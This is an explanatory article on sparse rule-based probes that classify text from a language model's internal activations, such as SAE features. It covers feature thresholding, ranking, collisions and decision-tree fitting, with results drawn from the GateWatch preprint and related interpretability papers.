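# Sparse Rule-Based Probes of Neural Network Activations

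## What a sparse rule-based probe is

A sparse rule-based probe is a small classifier that applies a short, written-out rule to a neural network's internal signals. For example, a probe on a language model that handles customer messages might decide whether a message is spam or which support desk should get it. The probe takes a few of the signals that the network already computes as it processes the text, turns each into a yes or a no, and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". "Sparse" means that the probe uses few signals, usually a handful out of many thousands. The most fully worked recent example is *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026), a preprint whose main set of probes uses 3.8 signals each on average.

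### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information along through the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this stream as the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. People usually use "neurons" to mean the individual units of a language model's MLP layers.

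Gemma-2-9B, the open Google model that Spanioli and David monitor, has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide. If each word of "Get your free prize" is one token, the model computes 4 × 42 × 3,584, or about 600,000, activations for the message. The model learned to produce these values during training, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations while the network stays unchanged. The term goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, probe error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers,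 even though the training objective applied only to the network's final output.

Belinkov (2021) gives the general definition of a probe in *Probing Classifiers*. A network *f* produces activations *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l* for an input *x*. The probe is a second function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to some property *z*, such as the part of speech of a word. Fitting *g* requires its own dataset, with every input labeled for *z*.

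The ordinary choice for *g* is logistic regression on all the coordinates of the activation vector, which makes it a dense probe. With a residual-stream vector *h* from Gemma-2-9B, it computes a score

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₃₅₈₄*h*₃₅₈₄

and converts the score to a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). With the usual cut-off of one half, the probe flags the input whenever *s* is above zero. Training consists of finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the labelled examples. This often works well. But anyone who asks why the probe flagged a particular message gets 3,584 products of a weight and an activation, and no single product means much.

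### Why single coordinates are hard to read, and what an SAE does about it

A coordinate rarely stands for a recognisable concept, for two reasons. One is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it uses the same dimensions for several of them, which is called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues show that many MLP neurons are polysemantic as a result, meaning that they respond to many unrelated words and phrases.

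The other reason is specific to the residual stream. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align a concept with a single neuron. The residual stream has no such step, so rotating its coordinate axes and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model essentially unchanged. Nothing favors representing a concept along coordinate 1,207 over a direction that combines all 3,584 coordinates. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, the stream lacks a "privileged basis".

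A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the concepts in an activation vector as separate entries in a longer list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual form as a network with a single hidden layer, trained on activations saved from a model whose weights stay frozen. Its encoder has one row of weights, one bias and, in the common JumpReLU design, one threshold for each feature. To compute feature *i*, the encoder multiplies the activation vector by row *i* and adds the bias. A result above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original activation vector from the features.

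*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the training objective as the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero features. The penalty favours few active features, and the reconstruction error stops the SAE from switching them all off. The SAEs in Spanioli and David's main comparison have 16,384 features, while the model's activations have 3,584 coordinates. Because there are more features than coordinates and only a few are active at once, a feature can specialise. Many features match something that a person can describe in a few words, such as promotional offers. Others have no clear meaning, and the short descriptions attached to features are sometimes wrong.

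Rule-based probes reduce each feature to a threshold feature, which is 1 if the original feature exceeded its threshold and 0 otherwise, regardless of its strength. Computing a threshold feature requires only one encoder row with its bias and threshold, not the other 16,383 rows. A neuron with a cut-off can be used instead, and older methods used neurons.

### One rule, worked through

Spanioli and David illustrate their system with a two-feature spam rule:

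*Flag the message if the "promotional offer" feature fired anywhere and the "personal name" feature did not fire at the last token.*

The phrases "anywhere" and "at the last token" are token rules. An SAE feature has a separate value at every token, but the probe needs one value for the whole message, so building the probe requires choosing a rule for reducing those values to one.

In "Get your free prize", the offer feature fires on "free" and "prize", so the offer condition holds. The name feature, which covers any way of addressing a person, fires on "your". But "your" is not the last token, so the name condition also supports flagging, and the probe flags the message. It does not flag "Thanks, John" because that message contains no offer and ends with a name, though either fact alone would be enough.

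If the token rule had checked whether the name feature fired *anywhere* in the message, the prize message would have passed, because the feature fires on "your". A reader can also see how to beat the current rule just by reading it, without running any test messages. "Claim your free prize, John" contains an offer, but the probe would pass it because it ends with a name.

The same rule can take several forms, and the literature on rule-based classifiers uses all of those in the table.

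| Form | How it decides | The spam rule in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | Go down an ordered list of if-then lines and stop at the first that applies | If name at the end, pass. Else if offer anywhere, flag. Else pass. |
| Decision tree | Ask one question at a time; each answer leads to another question or to a decision | Offer anywhere? If no, pass. If yes: name at the end? If yes, pass; if no, flag. |
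| OR-of-ANDs formula | Flag if every condition in at least one group holds | (offer anywhere AND NOT name at the end), a single group |
| Logic circuit | Send the yes/no values through connected gates such as AND, OR, NOT and XOR | A NOT gate on the name value, then an AND gate |
| Integer scoring system | Add up whole-number points and compare the total with a cut-off | Offer +1, name −1; flag at 1 or more |

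With two features, all five forms agree on every possible message, so the choice of form is a matter of taste. But a longer rule such as "at least three of these five features" takes one line as a scoring system and ten groups as an OR-of-ANDs formula. No scoring system can express "exactly one of these two features" (XOR), which a logic circuit can do with one gate. Each feature alone would have to reach the cut-off, and the cut-off would have to be above zero so that a message with neither feature is not flagged. A message with both features would then score at least twice the cut-off and be flagged when it shouldn't be. Spanioli and David make the same point against ordinary SAE probes, which also add up weighted features.

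### Copying a network and predicting a label

Two lines of research fit short rules to neural networks, and people often confuse them because the rules look alike.

Rule extraction takes a network that already makes the decision of interest and looks for a readable rule that gives the same outputs. Craven and Shavlik did this in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, with an algorithm called TREPAN. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's classifications, generates and labels more inputs the same way where it needs more data, and grows a decision tree from the results. They measured the tree's accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the network. On a heart-disease dataset the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of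 cases. On a DNA dataset the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Fidelity is the measure that matters for rule extraction, because a perfect copy of the network also makes the network's mistakes.

A probe predicts labels that people supply, such as "spam" or "not spam". The underlying language model was trained to continue text and may never output such labels, so the probe's accuracy is measured against the human labels, not the model's output. If the model answered questions about spam incorrectly, a good probe would still match the human labels.

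The two aims can use nearly all the same methods. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán fit trees to the outputs of an image network and note that the same trees could be fit to the true labels instead. The choice hardly matters for their networks, which make very few errors on their training data, but it matters a great deal for a language model whose output is a next token. One of the three construction methods in *GateWatch* is a hybrid. It fits an ordinary logistic probe and then converts it into a circuit, so the circuit copies the probe, but the labels still come from people.

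Neither exercise establishes how the network reaches its own outputs. Belinkov's main warning about probes is that a successful one shows that the information is present in the activations but does not show whether the model uses it. This limitation is acceptable if the goal is only to catch spam, but explaining the model's behaviour requires further experiments that change the activations and observe the effect.

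### History

Rule extraction is the oldest line of work behind these probes. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988, followed by a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. It separates "pedagogical" methods such as TREPAN, which use only the network's inputs and outputs, from "decompositional" methods, which build rules for individual internal units and then chain those rules together.

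The decompositional methods are the closest to today's rule-based probes because many of them already put thresholds on internal units. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) describe DeepRED, which fits a decision tree between each pair of neighbouring layers and turns the trees into OR-of-ANDs rules. Under a typical rule, a unit in layer 2 exceeds 0.5 if one unit in layer 1 exceeds 0.5 and another is at most 0.3. Reducing a continuous activation to two values loses a lot of information, so González and colleagues retrained the network until its units' activations were near one extreme or the other. A probe can't do this because it has to take the network as it is. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán judge that the early methods never scaled beyond very small networks.

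Later work made the problem easier by replacing only part of a network. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) fitted a decision tree to the 8,192 neurons of the last convolutional layer in VGG16, an image classifier, to replace all the layers after it. On 16 classes of images, the network had a test error of 6.79%. A tree using 1,366 neurons had an error of 7.90%, and a simpler tree with one leaf per class had an error of 9.56% using 408 neurons. These trees are sparse only compared with the full layer. They fall outside the definition used here because each split tests a weighted sum of many neurons rather than comparing a single neuron with a threshold.

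Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied how few neurons a probe needs in language models. They trained linear probes on at most *k* neurons to predict over 100 properties of text, using seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, many properties were spread over combinations of polysemantic neurons. The probes were sparse and predicted supplied labels, but they still used weighted sums of activations. The technique can also be applied directly to SAE features, as in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

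*NeuroLogic* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) brought logical rules to transformers. For each class, it selects the neurons whose activations best separate that class from the rest and gives each one a threshold. Each distinct on/off pattern among the class's examples becomes one AND-group in a large OR-of-ANDs formula. Many of these groups are incidental, so a decision tree then simplifies the formula. On MAGIC, one of the paper's small benchmarks, the final rules averaged six groups of 3.6 conditions, with 84.6% accuracy and 90.8% fidelity. The paper also applies the method to a six-layer transformer that sorts tweets by emotion. *NeuroLogic* counts as rule extraction because its stated aim is to approximate the network, but its rules over thresholded neurons look almost exactly like a rule-based probe.

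### What users hope to gain

The main attraction of a sparse rule-based probe is that a person can read its decision in full. One can list a dense probe's largest weights, but thousands of smaller ones also contribute to the score, whereas the spam rule includes everything that determines its decision. Whether people understand such rules better is a separate question, which Spanioli and David say they have not tested.

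Because the rule is readable, a reviewer can audit the probe's mistakes. They can see which features fired, at which tokens, and which condition decided the result, then judge whether the feature or the rule is at fault. Probes in general can memorise their training examples, which Gurnee and colleagues give as one reason to prefer sparse ones. Small rules have little capacity to do this, since a rule over four yes/no features can distinguish at most 16 kinds of message. The search for those four features can still overfit, because Spanioli and David start from about two million candidates, and with that many some will match the labels by chance.

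Spanioli and David estimate that their average probe takes about 14,000 multiply-and-add steps per token, while computing every feature of one 16,384-feature SAE takes about 59 million. Their probe therefore needs far less computation than one that uses the whole SAE. But a dense logistic probe on one layer takes only about 3,600 steps, one for each coordinate, which is as many as computing a single SAE feature. So when only one probe is needed, the main reason to choose theirs over a dense one is that people can read its rule.

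## Turning activations into a few yes/no features

A rule can only combine the yes/no features it is given, so much of the work on a rule-based probe happens before any rule exists. Spanioli and David derive three yes/no values from each of the 16,384 SAE features at each of 42 layers, which gives about two million candidates. An average rule uses about four. Narrowing the candidates that far means deciding which signals to read, at which layers and tokens, where to set the threshold, how to rank the candidates and how many to keep.

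### Neurons or SAE features

An MLP layer expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one. It then compresses the list back to the width of the stream, in a step called the down-projection. Reading neurons takes almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated them. Reading an SAE feature requires applying an extra encoder row, and someone must first have trained an SAE for that model and layer.

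People accept this drawback because they expect neurons to be polysemantic and concepts to be spread over many of them. Two papers from 2026 suggest that a small number of neurons is enough for at least some tasks.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the units that Llama 3.1 8B relies on to make a verb agree with its subject, as in continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the units with the highest estimates, and replaced the others with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, which is comparable to the result for SAE features.

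Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP layer's output after the down-projection. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. According to Arora and colleagues, this is probably because the neurons form a privileged basis, while the layer's output, like the residual stream, does not. Probes built on neurons should therefore use their activations before the down-projection. But this experiment concerns the units that drive a model's output, whereas a probe needs units that predict a label. A rule over 200 neurons would also be too long for anyone to read.

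Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, come closer to the problem of choosing features for a probe. They studied models that can call tools such as search engines, and trained detectors for three kinds of failure:

- over-calling, where the model calls a tool although none of those on offer fits the request
- missing, where it fails to call a tool that it needs
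- invalid arguments, where it calls a suitable tool with the wrong values

Ke and colleagues used failures that the models produced themselves. For over-calling and missing calls, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts where all eight failed or none did, which probably makes detection easier than it would be in use. They then fitted logistic regression to neuron activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, 1 or 2 neurons were enough to detect missing calls, 2 to 16 to detect over-calling, and about 128 to detect invalid arguments.

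Those counts are the smallest an unrestricted search found. The detectors that Ke and colleagues used kept 10 to 110 neurons for missing calls, 21 to 107 for over-calling and 255 to 742 for invalid arguments. Their AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random success, was about 0.90 to 1.00 for missing calls and over-calling and 0.86 to 0.90 for invalid arguments.

These detectors add up weighted activations, so they are not rule-based probes. But a logistic probe on one neuron is equivalent to a rule with a single threshold feature, because it flags an input exactly when that neuron passes a certain level. The result for missing calls therefore suggests that a short rule could detect them, while detecting invalid arguments may take a rule with 128 conditions, which would be too long to read.

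Many different sets of neurons carry the signal used to detect failures. Ke and colleagues first narrowed each model down to the few percent of neurons that write most strongly to the residual stream, and also tried random sets of the same size with the same number of neurons from each layer. The random sets detected failures almost as well, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.011. The signal is therefore easy to find, but a refit can select different neurons.

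SAE features have an advantage over neurons when a person has to read the rule. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides a machine-written description of each SAE feature that Spanioli and David use. These descriptions are attached only after the rule is finished, so a rule can easily include a feature whose description is vague or baffling. Spanioli and David did not build rules over neurons, so their results don't show how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using neurons instead of SAE features.

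### Which layers and which tokens

Spanioli and David use three token rules to summarise whether a feature fired across the tokens of a text:

- LAST is 1 if the feature fires at the final token.
- ANY is 1 if it fires at one or more tokens.
- COUNT2 is 1 if it fires at two or more tokens.

The table applies them to "Get your free prize", using the two features from the earlier spam rule. It renames the "personal name" feature "personal address" because the feature detects any way of addressing a person, including "your".

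| Feature | Get | your | free | prize | LAST | ANY | COUNT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional offer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal address | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LAST ignores firings at earlier tokens, although attention layers carry some information from those tokens forward to the final one. ANY catches a signal wherever it occurs, but it is sensitive to length. A feature that fires on one token in 500 for no relevant reason will fire at least once in about 4% of 20-token messages and about 86% of 1,000-token documents. If spam messages in the training data are longer than the others, this feature will look informative under ANY even though it has nothing to do with spam. COUNT2 is less sensitive to length because it tolerates one stray firing, but longer texts are still more likely to trigger it by chance.

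Spanioli and David measured how much accuracy improves when rules can use more of the model's layers and tokens. They built rules in five ways for each of 24 tasks and averaged the accuracy across tasks. Rules that used only layer 20 and the last token averaged 72.8%. Using all 42 layers, still at the last token, raised the average to 77.1%. Adding ANY and COUNT2, which let the rules use every token, raised it to 79.3%.

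Results for individual tasks varied widely around these averages. For rules with at most five logic gates produced by the paper's search method, adding ANY and COUNT2 raised test accuracy on 14 tasks, left it unchanged on three and lowered it on seven. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 76.7% at routing tickets to IT or HR, and from 89.3% to 95.5% at recognising five-star Amazon reviews. On a commonsense task, it fell from 64.4% to 59.9%.

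Extra features can hurt, even though a rule doesn't have to use them. The builder picks features using about a thousand labelled examples per task, and tripling the number of candidates triples the opportunities for a chance match. A feature that matches by chance can then push a better one off the list.

The finished rules of the 120 probes with full access (five for each task) used 527 features between them, from 40 of the 42 layers. Layers 15 to 26 supplied 64% of the features, more than twice what they would have if every layer had contributed equally. Layer 20, the only layer the comparison SAE probes could read, supplied 2.7%. The token rule was ANY for 47% of the features, LAST for 39% and COUNT2 for 14%.

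In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression on SAE features from an early, a middle and a late layer of each of three Gemma 2 models. Again, the middle layer usually scored slightly higher than the other two.

The best layer and token to read still depend on what the probe should detect. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, Ke and colleagues found that detection of missing calls became perfect at layer 21 and remained so in later layers, while detection of invalid arguments was about equally good at every layer. A probe can detect over-calling and missing calls at the final token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The arguments don't exist at that point, so the detector for invalid arguments averages over the tokens of the finished tool call.

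Reasoning before the answer complicates this further. When Ke and colleagues let four Qwen3 models reason before acting, the signal for over-calling was generally stronger at the end of the reasoning than at the end of the prompt. Average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks real failures at the top, rose in all four models, including from 0.083 to 0.676 in Qwen3-4B. AUROC rose in three models and fell in one. A LAST feature read at the end of the prompt would have missed most of that signal.

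### Where to set the threshold

The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B come with a threshold for every feature, and Spanioli and David reuse these thresholds. A feature fires at a token if the SAE gives it a nonzero value. This requires no tuning, but the thresholds come from the SAEs' training, which had nothing to do with spam. If strong firings of the offer feature indicate spam and weak ones come from ordinary talk about shopping, the built-in threshold does not separate them.

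Gallifant and colleagues set the threshold after combining the tokens. They add up a feature's values over the whole text,

*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

where *f*ₜ is the value at token *t*, and set the yes/no feature to 1 if *F* is greater than 1. Suppose a feature fires on five tokens with a value of 0.3 each. The sum is 1.5, so the answer is yes. If it fires once with a value of 0.8, the answer is no. ANY would give yes both times. The two methods can differ only for features whose built-in threshold is below 1, because otherwise a single firing is enough to push the sum past 1.

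Reducing a number to yes or no discards information, but in Gallifant and colleagues' experiments it often didn't reduce accuracy. When they summed all the feature values and then applied the threshold, the yes/no features beat both a bag-of-words classifier and a probe on the model's raw activations in their main comparison. When they first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token, the threshold could lower the score, and the original values of those features sometimes did slightly better than the full set of yes/no features. They chose the full yes/no set as their default because it performed about as well with less computation.

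This is only weak evidence about short rules, because the classifier had at least 16,000 yes/no features. If one feature doesn't distinguish a weak firing from a strong one, others can make up for the lost information, but a rule with four features has too few others for that.

Results from Spanioli and David give a rough idea of how much accuracy a probe loses by using yes/no features. On the last token at layer 20, a weighted sum of up to 256 yes/no features reached 79.2% mean accuracy. An SAE probe using the original feature values at the same layer and token reached 81.7%, with non-zero weights on 265 features on average. Some of the 2.5-point gap probably comes from the thresholds. The rest could come from how each probe selected its features, or from rounding the weights to whole numbers in the yes/no version.

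Neurons have no built-in threshold, so the builder has to choose one for each neuron from the labelled data. Neuron activations can also be negative, which SAE feature activations can't. Ke and colleagues found that ignoring the sign and using only the size of each neuron's activation lowered AUROC for invalid arguments by 0.02 to 0.04. The builder must therefore decide whether "yes" means an unusually high or an unusually low activation, and a neuron that is informative at both extremes needs two threshold features.

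### Ranking the candidates

The simplest way to rank candidates is to look at one feature at a time and compare its average in the two classes. Gallifant and colleagues do this with the summed values. For feature *i*, the score is

*d*ᵢ = | mean of *F*ᵢ over positive texts − mean of *F*ᵢ over negative texts |

and the features with the highest scores stay. One drawback is that the score depends on scale. A feature whose values run into the hundreds can outrank a more reliable one whose values stay near 1.

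Yes/no features don't have this problem. The average of a value that is always 0 or 1 is just the share of texts where it is 1, so the difference in means becomes a difference between two firing rates. Spanioli and David call it firing asymmetry and use it to rank all their candidates:

*r* = | P(*b* = 1 given *y* = 1) − P(*b* = 1 given *y* = 0) |

Here *b* is the yes/no feature and *y* is the label. A feature that fires in 60% of spam and 10% of other messages has *r* = 0.5. Because of the absolute value, a feature that fires mainly in legitimate messages can rank just as high, and the rule can use it with a NOT.

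When the two classes are equally common, as they are in the training samples for *GateWatch*, the best rule that uses only one feature has an accuracy of (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the feature's firing asymmetry. In the example, flagging every message where the feature fires classifies 60% of the spam and 90% of the other messages correctly, which averages to 75%. Ranking features by *r* therefore ranks them by how accurate each would be as a probe on its own.

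Mutual information is a common alternative. It measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(*b*; *y*) = Σ P(*b*, *y*) log₂ [ P(*b*, *y*) / (P(*b*) P(*y*)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of feature and label. The result is 0 bits for a useless feature and, with balanced classes, 1 bit for a perfect one.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose feature A fires in 50% of spam and 30% of other messages, while feature B fires in 20% of spam and never in other messages. Both have *r* = 0.2, but A carries about 0.03 bits of information and B about 0.11, because a message where B fires is certain to be spam. B is the better choice for a rule that joins several conditions with OR, because it catches some spam without adding false alarms, whereas A would flag 30% of legitimate messages.

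L1-penalised regression considers the features together. It fits a logistic probe while minimising

prediction error + λ (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight has to reduce the error by enough to pay for itself, so most weights end up at exactly zero, and the features with non-zero weights are the selection. If two features fire on nearly the same texts, the penalty discourages keeping both, while a one-at-a-time ranking would put them side by side at the top. The method is unreliable about *which* of the two it keeps.

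Running such a regression over every candidate takes a lot of computation, so researchers often narrow the pool first. Ke and colleagues select neurons by how strongly each one writes to the residual stream. One of Spanioli and David's three construction methods selects features by firing asymmetry, then runs an L1 regression on only those features.

Even a crude ranking can find useful features. Gallifant and colleagues ranked SAE features by difference in means and used them to detect toxic text in several languages with Gemma-2-9B. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both classes equal weight. The top ten features scored slightly lower than the full set at layer 9 (0.72 against 0.76) and layer 20 (0.76 against 0.79), and slightly higher at layer 31 (0.79 against 0.77).

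The reported scores for the top 10, top 20 and top 50 features are identical to two decimals in all twelve settings. If they are correct, features 11 to 50 added nothing, but the match is odd enough that the scores are worth checking again before anyone relies on them.

### Features that only work together

One-at-a-time rankings have a blind spot. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two features fires, and that all four combinations are equally common:

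| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two features together determine the label completely. But each feature fires in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so its firing asymmetry and its mutual information with the label are both zero. Both features therefore rank at the bottom.

The two features would lose their place to pure noise. With 462 positive and 462 negative examples, a feature that fires at random half the time will typically show an asymmetry of about 0.03 by chance, and the largest chance asymmetry among two million candidates could be several times that. L1-penalised regression doesn't select the pair either, because no weighted sum can represent their XOR pattern, and the best weight for both features is zero.

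This is a particular problem for *GateWatch* because its circuits can use XOR gates, but its ranking can discard the pairs that need those gates before they reach a circuit. Spanioli and David acknowledge that the ranking may favour AND and OR circuits and miss useful combinations, and they leave better selection to future work.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The table is a worst case because both features fire as often as neither does, whereas SAE features are inactive most of the time. If neither fires in 40% of texts and each of the other three combinations occurs in 20%, then feature 1 fires in half of the positive texts but only a third of the negative ones. This gives it an asymmetry of 0.17, which might be enough for it to be kept. The less often both fire, the closer the label is to a plain OR, which one-at-a-time rankings handle well.

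Checking every pair would solve the problem for XOR, but two million candidates form about two trillion pairs. It takes less computation to keep a few thousand candidates by some loose criterion and test only the pairs among those. This helps only if the criterion keeps both members of the XOR pair.

### How many to keep

After ranking the candidates, the builder keeps the top *K* and looks for a rule that uses them. If *K* is too small, texts with opposite labels start to have identical feature values. Spanioli and David describe two prompts with opposite labels whose top eight features are 01010011 and 01010000. With only the top four, both become 0101, which they call a collision. A rule would give both prompts the same answer and get one wrong, as would a larger or more complex classifier using the same four features.

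Collisions put a ceiling on accuracy. For each pattern *p*, let *n*₀(*p*) be the number of negative examples with that pattern and *n*₁(*p*) the number of positive ones. The best any classifier can do is to give the majority answer for every pattern, so its accuracy over *N* examples is at most

(1/*N*) Σ max( *n*₀(*p*), *n*₁(*p*) )

with the sum running over all patterns. Say 100 messages fall into three patterns. Pattern 01 covers 30 spam messages and 10 others, pattern 11 covers 5 and 25, and pattern 00 covers 0 and 30. The majority answers get 30 + 25 + 30 = 85 messages right, so the ceiling is 85%. Notice that 70 of the 100 messages share a pattern with a message of the opposite label. The share of examples in collisions can be much larger than the share that a classifier must get wrong.

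Spanioli and David counted collisions for a task that asks whether a tweet expresses sadness, using an earlier version of their system that had only LAST features:

| *K* | Distinct patterns | Examples in collisions | Share of all examples | Test patterns seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 2,376 | 95.08% | not given |
| 16 | 1,178 | 1,292 | 51.70% | 53.63% |
| 32 | 2,119 | 192 | 7.68% | 13.29% |
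| 64 | 2,263 | 41 | 1.64% | 8.07% |
| 128 | 2,289 | 5 | 0.20% | 6.78% |

With eight features, nearly every tweet shares a pattern with a tweet of the opposite label. In each of the 136 patterns that have both labels, the best possible classifier would get at least one tweet and at most half the tweets wrong, so the accuracy ceiling is between 52% and 95%. With 128 features, the ceiling is 99.9%.

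But that high ceiling means little, because the 128 features split the task's 2,499 tweets into 2,289 patterns, so almost every tweet has its own pattern. A classifier could reach the ceiling by memorising the patterns, but it could not then classify most new tweets, since only 6.78% of the test patterns also occur in the training data. A rule can classify new patterns only because it ignores most features and treats many patterns alike.

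*GateWatch* builds rules for several values of *K* and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 100 labelled examples held back from fitting. If a rule's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 examples will typically be off by about four points in either direction, so the choice of *K* involves a fair amount of luck. To show what an ideal choice would have achieved, Spanioli and David also pick *K* by test accuracy, which would be cheating in a real evaluation. This raises the mean accuracy of their five-gate search rules from 80.5% to 81.7%.

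A larger *K* also doesn't prevent collisions in the finished rule. A rule with five two-input gates can use at most six features, which gives at most 64 possible patterns however many candidates there were at the start. When Spanioli and David gave the features from their finished search rules to more flexible classifiers, accuracy barely changed. The few selected features, rather than the logic combining them, limited the accuracy of those rules.

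## Fitting a short rule to the features

Once a builder has a shortlist of yes/no features, they need to find a short rule that predicts the label from them. Algorithms for this have existed for decades. Any of them can run on activation features, because a column that records whether the "promotional offer" feature fired has the same form as a column that records whether a patient smokes. But most of the evidence on how well these algorithms work comes from tabular data such as patient records, where somebody chose each column for a reason. Activation features number in the millions, and many overlap by construction. For example, LAST can only be 1 when ANY is 1.

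### Greedy decision trees

The usual way to grow a decision tree is greedy. The algorithm tries splitting the examples on each feature and keeps the split that best separates the two classes. It then repeats the process in each resulting group until a group contains only one label or the tree reaches its depth limit. Each final group, or leaf, predicts its most common label. CART and C4.5 are the standard algorithms of this kind.

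A common way to choose a split is to take the feature with the lowest value of

(*n*₁/*n*) H(*p*₁) + (*n*₀/*n*) H(*p*₀), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *n*₁ of the *n* examples have the feature, and *p*₁ is the share of those that are positive. *n*₀ and *p*₀ are the same quantities for the examples without it. H is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group, so a low score means the split leaves both sides nearly pure. At the first split, choosing the lowest score picks the same feature as ranking by mutual information. After that, the algorithm recomputes the score within each branch, which a fixed ranking can't do. If a second offer feature fires on the same messages as the first, it adds nothing within either branch, so the tree leaves it out.

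Several projects have grown greedy trees on activations, including two meant to copy a network. *NeuroLogic* uses a tree to simplify its formula. *ERIC* (2020) applies an algorithm similar to C4.5 to the filters of an image network, and sets each filter's threshold to the average size of its response to the training images.

*Decision Trees with Features*, a worked example from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closer to a rule-based probe. It uses SAE features of Llama-3-8B to classify financial news as good or bad for investors. Goodfire compared 100 positive and 100 negative texts to find 85 candidate features, then fitted a small greedy tree to every set of one, two or three of them. The tree algorithm also chose each feature's threshold.

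| Features per tree | Sets tried | Best F1 | Balanced accuracy of that tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.686 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 3,570 | 0.717 | 70.4% |
| 3 | 98,770 | 0.727 | 68.8% |

These scores are low, and they probably still overstate how well the trees perform. With balanced classes, a classifier that always answers "good" has an F1 of 0.667. Goodfire also picked the best tree of each size by its score on the test half of roughly 300 texts, some of which had already been used to select the 85 features. With 98,770 sets tried on about 150 test texts, the best score could owe a lot to chance. That search took 45 minutes. At the same speed, trying all sets of four would take about 15 hours, so brute force becomes impractical at about the length of an average *GateWatch* rule.

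### Provably optimal trees

A greedy algorithm never reconsiders its first split, even if a different start would have led to a better tree. Optimal-tree algorithms look for the best tree overall. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.02, an extra leaf has to correct at least 2 in every 100 training examples to be worth adding.

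The algorithm uses branch and bound to avoid checking every tree. For example, with 100 messages and λ = 0.02, suppose a tree that splits only on feature 2 makes six errors and has two leaves, giving a loss of 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. For trees that start with feature 1, the algorithm has so far solved only the "yes" side, where the best possible subtree contributes 0.09. The "no" side needs at least one leaf, which adds 0.02, so every tree that starts with feature 1 has a loss of at least 0.11. The algorithm can discard all of them without examining the "no" side. It also stores results for reuse, because the messages with feature 1 and without feature 2 form the same group whichever feature is split on first.

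In the worst case, a search over *k* features to depth *d* still involves on the order of (2*k*)*ᵈ* subproblems. For depth three, that is about two million with 64 features and about 6 × 10¹⁹ with two million features. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of existing methods at tens of features and shallow trees, so anyone building a probe would first have to rank the candidate features and discard the low-ranked ones.

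SPLIT searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree. It chooses the top splits assuming that all later ones will be greedy, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On a bike-rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000, with almost the same result. A simpler variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead from one split at a time and usually took about a second.

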